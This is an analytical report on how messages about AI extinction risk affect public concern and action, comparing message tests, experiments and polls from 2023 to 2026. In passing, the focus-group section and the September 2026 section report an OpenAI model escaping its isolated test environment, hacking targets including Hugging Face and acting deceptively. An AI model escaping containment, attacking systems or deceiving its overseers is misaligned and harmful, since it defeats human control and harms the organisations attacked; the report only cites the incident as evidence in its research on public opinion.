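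Support for a policy can depend heavily on the alternative offered. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 1,007 likely American voters chose between policies. A ban on local data centres got 57% when the alternative was to allow them with no AI-specific rules, but the identically worded ban got only 38% when the alternative was to allow them with safety rules.

A MaxDiff score can also hide strong disagreement. A message that 40 people pick as most compelling and 40 pick as least compelling scores zero, the same as a message that nobody picks as either. The divisive message might bring a campaign more volunteers.

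### Do extinction messages fail?

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk is "not an effective theme for engaging the public". Their test supports the narrower claim that the three messages about existential risk that they tested appealed to Americans less than most of the other 15 messages.

Chance is unlikely to explain the low score, because each message appeared about 3,500 times, but the wording might. One mental health message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore," did so badly that it pulled down the average for the whole theme, while the other two averaged about zero. Each theme had only three messages, so the wording could have lowered the score for existential risk too.

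The test had no control group and didn't measure concern before and after reading, so it can't show whether any message changed anyone's mind. Participants also had to judge what would make them act, and they may judge badly. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the risk to their own job as a political issue, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. So the message people find most compelling may not be the one that gets them to write to a politician.

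The researchers' jobs might also have affected their conclusions. Two of the four belong to the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public awareness of AI's risks, and a third works for Blue State, an agency that runs campaigns. People in such jobs need a clear recommendation about what to say. But the researchers take extinction seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want it to come last.

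The best argument for their reading is that political attention is scarce. A leaflet has one headline and a politician may read one paragraph of a letter, so campaigners need to know which message is strongest, even if several would work. Agreement is not enough to get attention. In the AI Policy Institute survey, 84% agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should make sure someone addresses it. Yet AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues in importance in Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026), although it had risen more than any other issue in the previous year.

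However, the Seismic messages were tested only against other messages about AI, while AI competes for political attention with housing, health care and immigration. A message about jobs could therefore beat one about extinction and still leave AI in 29th place.

### Why the experiments seem to disagree

The controlled experiments by Hoes and Gilardi and by Johanna showed that extinction messages can change beliefs and policy views. Neither result conflicts with the Seismic ranking.

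Suppose 10% of people would sign a petition after reading nothing, 14% after reading about extinction and 18% after reading about jobs. An experiment with a control group would show that the extinction message increases signing, and a MaxDiff test would probably rank it below the jobs message. Both results would be correct, but the ranking could be the same if the extinction message instead reduced signing to 8%, in which case it would be fair to say that the message fails.

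Vividness alone may not be enough to move people to act. In the preregistered climate experiment *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), people read vivid letters that AI had written in the voice of someone from the future. The letters stirred emotions but did not make people more likely to act, and a letter from the reader's own future child did not do meaningfully better than one from a stranger.

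### Tests of action and votes

A randomised, preregistered British trial probably comes closest to testing what moves people to act. Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, ran it in March 2026 with 3,467 adults, according to *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post by a technology entrepreneur on the forum LessWrong. Participants read about AI harms, reported how willing they were to act, and could sign a real petition for AI regulation.

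On an index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The index is presumably relative, since the top harm scored exactly 100, and extinction's score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people acted.

More than a quarter of participants signed the petition. Signing is better evidence of action than a survey answer, but the overall figure doesn't show which harm persuaded people to sign, or how many would have signed without reading anything. Social Change Lab planned eight groups in each country in its funding proposal, *how to mobilize people on ai risk experimental message testing*. If the British trial kept to that plan, each group had about 430 people, which is enough to reliably detect a difference of about eight percentage points in the share who signed, but the trial could easily have missed a smaller one.

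The British and American rankings agree about extinction but not about jobs. Jobs came first in the Seismic test and well behind the environment in the other ranking. The Seismic test had no environmental theme, so it didn't compare jobs with polluted water or higher electricity bills. The countries and methods also differed.

Anger was the only emotion that predicted action in the British trial. In a 2025 article for Waging Nonviolence, Social Change Lab had already named anger as the most obvious ingredient of a successful movement. Perhaps a biased hiring program makes people angrier than extinction does because they can blame the company that uses it. If so, an extinction message that blames particular companies might move more people to act than one about a distant catastrophe. But anger may not cause action, since people who are already politically active might get angry more easily.

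The post is not a fully reliable account of the trial. It credits Trippenbach and colleagues with the idea that extinction lacks a hero or a victim, but they describe the barrier as a lack of personal reference points. It also cites Seismic's five-country survey as evidence that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Trippenbach and colleagues cite the same survey, among others, but describe this concern as steady at around 60%.

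Some tests have measured votes instead. Blue Rose Research combined experiments on more than 1,000 political videos and found that populist messages about AI raised support for Democrats more than videos on other topics did. The example it published warns of mass unemployment, then promises a guaranteed job, health care and housing, paid for by the companies and billionaires who profit from AI. The promises may have swayed viewers more than the warning did. The published results don't compare these videos with any about extinction.

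The video also warned that AI was "projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs" within five years. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), by the Washington technology think tank ITIF, objects that this figure has no credible basis and that the survey's questions were leading. This criticism doesn't show that the video failed to win votes, but exaggeration may have contributed to its success, so the video is a poor guide to how well an accurate message about jobs would do.

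Blue Rose's survey also gives some reason to doubt that people respond mainly to threats to themselves. Of those surveyed, 79% were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from AI, while 56% were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job to AI in the next year. The second question covered only the next year, which could explain some of the gap. But the British trial also found that concern for other people helped move participants to act.

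Being concrete seems to help optimistic messages too. *Persuasion with Precision* (2026), a study by the consultancy Teneo of how to win support for AI in Britain, included a randomised survey of 2,004 adults. Messages about practical benefits, such as shorter waiting times in the National Health Service, persuaded people more than grand visions of how AI might transform society. Messages about extinction may therefore do badly partly because they are so sweeping, and not only because they are frightening.

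### Should campaigners start with extinction?

Some campaigners argue that they should start with harms people already care about, even if they themselves fear extinction most. Trippenbach and colleagues think that public anger over, say, a teenager's suicide after using a chatbot could lead to laws that also reduce catastrophic risk. Such laws might require companies to test AI systems before release, allow independent audits or make companies liable for harm. Regulators could later use the same powers against larger dangers. The researchers accept that politicians might stop at age limits for chatbots.

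*extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites a British precedent. After 14-year-old Molly Russell died and a coroner partly blamed online content, public attention moved from harmful posts to platform design. The Online Safety Act that followed covered far more than the original problem, and ministers have kept adding to it. By the post's own account, its least proven claim is that laws like this overlap with the rules needed for the most powerful AI.

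It also compares a London protest about extinction risk, which drew about 300 people, with a small-town petition in Pennsylvania that gathered more than 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre. The comparison is not quite fair, since signing a petition takes much less effort than travelling to a protest.

Others think campaigners should say directly that AI could kill everyone. Soares, in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, gives four reasons. People notice when campaigners argue for something other than their main concern, and stop trusting them. Hiding the main concern is probably unnecessary, because politicians often respond well to hearing it. Rules against deepfakes or AI-assisted terrorism wouldn't stop a company from building superintelligence. And there may not be enough time to shift the public's attention slowly from familiar problems to extinction.

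The two sides disagree most clearly about whether laws against present harms would also reduce extinction risk. Trippenbach and colleagues expect the same tests and audits to be useful against both kinds of danger. Soares accepts some overlap but thinks the world is very unlikely to deal with superintelligence without addressing it directly. A message test can't settle this, because it depends on what the laws would do. Researchers could more easily test whether audiences notice when a speaker is holding back. They could ask people who fear extinction to record one talk about jobs and another about extinction, then have listeners rate how sincere each sounds.

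Soares's evidence about audiences comes mainly from private conversations and reactions to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. At one dinner, guests worried about AI brought up AI-assisted terrorism, and an elected official replied that they were more worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published before the book came out, Soares recalls asking roughly seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five gave strong praise, one gave qualified support and one had no time. But most of the elected officials and people working in AI whom he and his co-author approached declined to comment. None of this shows how the general public would react.

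Soares and a friend who helped write SB 1047, the California bill on catastrophic risk, drew opposite lessons from its veto. The friend thought a slightly weaker bill might have passed. Soares thought politicians saw it as ordinary regulation of a new industry because its supporters had not said clearly enough that lives were at stake. The veto fits both accounts, as MIRI's essay acknowledges.

Different messages may suit different audiences. The LessWrong post opposes leading with extinction in public, but it says the three-person team at the campaign group ControlAI won the support of more than 100 British parliamentarians with the extinction message. Officials have staff who can study an unfamiliar risk, while a voter may give it only a few seconds. This would explain why Soares finds that directness works in meetings while the surveys find that extinction ranks last. Keeping the messages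 apart is harder in practice, because journalists and voters can read what campaigners tell politicians.

Campaigners could also start with familiar harms and move on to extinction. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious played messages to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who recorded their reactions on a dial as they listened. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, then describing a recent incident, and finally raising catastrophic risk and regulation.

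The first round described no incident and instead cited warnings from Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, which were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. The second round replaced the warnings with a real case in which an OpenAI model escaped its isolated test environment, hacked targets including the AI company Hugging Face, and acted deceptively. Many participants were horrified and no longer found catastrophe implausible.

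This is some of the most direct evidence that a concrete event can make a larger AI danger more believable, although the event was a loss of control rather than a weapon choosing a target. The evidence is still weak because Engagious had no control group and changed other parts of the script between rounds, including adding an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction. No group heard about extinction first, so we can't tell whether the order mattered.

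In the first round, people supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. One would require companies to have a "kill switch" to turn off AI in a crisis. So campaigners may be able to win support for some safety rules without convincing people that AI could cause extinction. But none of the six would ban companies from building superintelligence, so Soares would probably consider them inadequate.

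## Do the experimental effects match what happened to public opinion?

In experiments, reading about AI extinction usually raises concern a little. Americans have heard warnings about it since early 2023, but about as many were concerned in April 2026 as three years earlier. Later in 2026, YouGov reported a large rise since 2023 among liberals and almost no change among conservatives. The warnings may have contributed to the rise among liberals, but polls can't separate their effect from the effects of other events.

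### One question over three years

YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults in April 2023 how concerned they were "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". It has repeated the question several times since.

| When | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |
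| March–April 2026 | 45% |

Most of the later polls had about 1,100 participants. A difference of less than about 5.5 points between two polls of that size could easily be due to chance. The fall to 36%, which MarketingProfs reported, and the recovery by YouGov (2026)'s spring poll were both larger than that, but the one-point gap between the first and last polls could easily be due to chance.

*Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, a YouGov article, reports that concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026. Among conservatives, it went from 45% to 44%.

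Much of the liberal increase may have come after April 2026. If liberals make up a quarter to a third of adults, a 19-point rise among them would add five or six points to the national figure, and no such increase had appeared by April. This is only a rough inference, because the April poll had a 3.8-point margin of error and concern among moderates may have fallen. YouGov seems to have published the comparison in early September, so the increase may have begun before that month's warnings.

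Politics might explain why only liberals changed. President Trump has promoted AI as an economic priority and dismissed warnings about existential risk, which could have made conservatives discount them. In Engagious's dial tests, warnings from the heads of AI companies also convinced liberals more than conservatives.

Concern rose faster in Britain in 2023. YouGov (2023) had asked Britons for six years to pick the most likely causes of human extinction from a list, and the share who chose AI suddenly rose by 10 points, to about 17%. The extinction statement made headlines that year, but many people also first heard of ChatGPT then.

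### Why other polls give such different numbers

In September 2026, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The gap between this figure and YouGov's 45% from April may reflect question wording more than a rise in concern, because a similar wording produced a similar figure three years earlier. In an August 2023 YouGov poll, 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans said that AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race, according to WIOD's *Poll* (2023), a short report by a Florida radio station.

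People can more easily accept that AI *could* threaten humanity than that it *will* end humanity. Quinnipiac also interviews people by phone, and only about 2% of its respondents gave no opinion, while 18% chose "not sure" in YouGov's online survey.

Some answers are hard to reconcile. When YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, 41% were concerned. This figure should be well above the one for AI alone, because "a technology" covers nuclear weapons as well as AI.

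Far fewer people mention AI when nobody suggests it to them. In summer 2024 Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction within a century. 9% named AI, compared with 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, and 25% for asteroids and other cosmic events.

The contrast with the 17% who had picked AI from YouGov's list is larger than it looks. Nearly everyone in the Rethink Priorities survey gave three answers, while people choosing from the list seem to have picked about two. The extra answers should have raised the Rethink Priorities figure for every danger, and may have done so for climate change, which only 38% picked from the list. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may not think of AI until someone mentions it, or may think of it but worry about looking silly.

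Prompted questions also differ from one another. The table shows Americans' answers in April 2023. The first figure is from YouGov, and the rest are from a poll of 2,444 adults by Rethink Priorities (2023).

| What people said | Share |
|---|---|
| Concerned about AI ending the human race | 46% |
| In daily life, worry a fair amount or more about AI's negative effects | 28% |
| Extinction from AI is at least moderately likely within 50 years | 22% |
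| Extinction from AI is at least moderately likely within 10 years | 9% |
| AI is the single most likely cause of human extinction | 4% |

Nearly half the public could say the possibility concerned them even though most of them seldom thought about it. Everyday worry was also more closely linked to expecting net harm from AI than to expecting extinction. Rethink Priorities thinks this may be because losing a job is easier to imagine, but the question about harm and good may also have covered more things that people worry about.

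Concern about extinction is an even weaker guide to political priorities. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026. In it, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% listed AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and still left AI out of their top two, so only about 2% thought extinction likely and ranked AI that highly. Most of the people who put AI in their top two must therefore have had other reasons.

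Other dangers from AI rank higher among people's fears. In a spring 2026 survey by Chapman University, AI harming the political process ranked third and AI hurting the economy ranked seventh among all the fears it asked about, according to Marketplace's *Americans increasingly fear AI, new survey finds* (2026). This was the first time fears about AI reached the top ten.

### The warnings of September 2026

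In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, personally estimated the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *AISN #81*, described a surge in public attention. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called on the leading American companies to cooperate in slowing AI development, and that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea.

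That headline refers to a Politico poll of 2,064 adults on 13–15 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% called the destruction of humanity by AI "almost certain", 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. These add up to 63%, but "moderate" is an easy answer for anyone who is unsure. The poll did not ask whether people were terrified, and only 37% chose one of the two stronger answers.

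A poll taken only after the warnings can't show whether they changed anyone's mind. Without an earlier answer to the same question, 63% could be a rise, a fall or no change. The poll does show that 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Trump voters. About half of Americans thought that the AI leaders believed what they were saying, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

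Answers about policy depend just as much on the options offered. Politico found that 48% wanted to pause AI development when the alternative was to continue. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% chose to stop until someone could evaluate the safety of powerful systems, while 47% preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise reported that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

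Questions repeated in the same words are much more useful, but Our World in Data notes that they are rare in polling on AI. In March 2026, 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac that they expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, according to *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026). When Quinnipiac repeated the question at the end of September, the figure was 53%. Months of alarming news had not made people more pessimistic on this measure, though someone can become more afraid of extinction without expecting AI to do more harm in their daily life.

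YouGov, by contrast, reported growing worry in *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* and in *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, the second of which followed a week of warnings. Even if concern about extinction jumped that month, nobody could tell from the polls which event was responsible, because the resignation, Amodei's essay and new reports about OpenAI's agents attacking Hugging Face all reached the public within about ten days.

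### The war in Iran

The American and Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, exposed the public to a concrete harm involving AI. Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system made by Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike during the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) says press reports citing American officials attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, and Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

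In YouGov's next poll, after a month of war, 45% were concerned about AI ending the human race, compared with 43% in June 2025. Allowing for chance, the true change was probably between a fall of about 3 points and a rise of about 8. News of this kind is therefore unlikely to have made people much more worried about extinction, but it could have had a modest spillover effect of the sort an experiment might find.

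When the same poll asked whom people trusted more to decide on the use of deadly force, 53% chose American military leaders, 3% chose the military's AI systems and 16% trusted both equally. In addition, 44% were very concerned about AI creating harmful weapons, compared with 18% about the end of the human race, so some people were more worried about the weapons than about extinction. Neither result measures the war's effect on these views.

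During those weeks, Anthropic was also in a public dispute with the Pentagon over whether the military could use its AI for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In early March, 44% of Americans told YouGov (2026) that companies should be able to restrict military use of their tools, while 25% said the military should be able to use them however it wanted. Democrats favoured restrictions by 64% to 10%, and Republicans opposed them by 47% to 24%. A reader who turned against military AI might have been reacting to the school, the dispute, or the president, who was a party to both.

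AI was also unpopular before most people could have known what it had done in the war. *People really hate AI but not as much as Iran—or Democrats* (Angelo, 2026) reports an NBC News poll that started the day before the first strikes and ended on 3 March, in which 46% of voters viewed AI negatively and 26% positively. The share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs also rose, from 73% in 2025 to 79% in 2026 (Gallup, 2026).

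The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) avoided one of these problems by interviewing the same 1,241 Americans in February and March and again in June and July. The share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country fell from 42% to 40%, a change that could be due to chance. Opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%.

That is a large change in four months on a concrete, local issue. Views of AI in general did not shift with it, at least on this measure. The survey had no question about extinction, so it can't show whether concern about it changed.

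The first round of interviews happened to begin 11 days before the war and end three weeks into it, so researchers could compare people interviewed before 28 February with those interviewed afterwards. Interview dates are rarely random, because keen participants reply first, so the two groups may differ in other ways, but the second interview would help to correct for that. If the interviews had included a question about extinction, this comparison would have given better evidence about the war's effect than any of the national polls.

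### Why experiments and trends can diverge

A flat trend in public concern is compatible with real effects in the experiments. Suppose an article raises concern about extinction by 0.20 standard deviations, which is small for these experiments. If 45% of people were initially concerned and every adult read the article, that share would rise by about eight percentage points. If only a quarter of adults read it, the share would rise by two points, which is too small a change for a poll of 1,100 people to detect.

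Three years of articles may not add up to a larger effect, because effects fade. Alan Gerber and colleagues randomised when and where television advertisements for the governor of Texas ran in 2006, and reported in 2011 that the advertisements had a strong effect on voting intentions that had largely vanished a week later. The effects of written arguments seem to last longer. In *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (2018), Alexander Coppock and colleagues had people read a newspaper opinion piece and surveyed them again after ten days and after a month. Roughly half the initial effect remained after ten days, and it declined little after that.

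Now suppose that the effect of the extinction article halves every ten days, which is more pessimistic, and that someone reads a new one every ten days. Just after each article, their concern is above its starting point by

0.20 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 0.40

standard deviations at most. Steady coverage raises concern to a plateau, and concern sinks again when the coverage stops. YouGov's figures for 2023 to 2025 look a little like this, with a high point in the spring when the warnings first made the news and a low point in late 2024. Nobody has shown that coverage caused the pattern, and people were also getting used to chatbots that helped with homework and did not kill anyone.

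The other reason is that people who have already heard a message respond less when they hear it again. In 2012, the political scientists James Druckman and Thomas Leeper called this "pretreatment" and warned that it can hide the effect of a message that has already worked. This fits the Harvard audience, where newcomers to the subject raised their estimates the most. In the late 2024 poll, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about the end of the human race, compared with 36% overall. The more knowledgeable group may have absorbed the warnings earlier, though worried people also have more reason to read about AI.

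These two problems bias the experiments in opposite directions. A survey taken minutes after reading overstates the lasting effect of one more article, because the effect fades. It also understates the combined effect of all the earlier articles, because the control group has read many of them too.

Outside the laboratory, people also hear opposing views. Someone following the news in September 2026 heard the warnings, but also heard the president dismiss them and commentators call them a sales pitch.

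### Did the warnings fail to mobilise the public?

Trippenbach and colleagues argued in 2025 that two years of warnings about extinction had failed to engage the public. The polls available then mostly support this claim. Concern was no higher in June 2025 than in 2023, and it was well below its 2023 level for part of the time in between.

In 2026 the claim became harder to defend as a general rule. The 19-point rise among liberals was large, and it was on extinction itself, which Trippenbach and colleagues had considered too remote for most people. But 2026 brought new reasons for concern, such as the attack on Hugging Face, as well as new warnings. Warnings may work much better once people can connect them to something that has happened, in which case both sides of the argument about messages would be partly right.

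People can also be concerned about AI without acting on it. The clearest sign of people acting on AI in 2026 was the resistance to data centres, where the complaints are usually local. The poll in which 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues came three months before the September warnings. Repeating it would show whether those warnings made AI a higher political priority or only led more people to tell pollsters they were worried.
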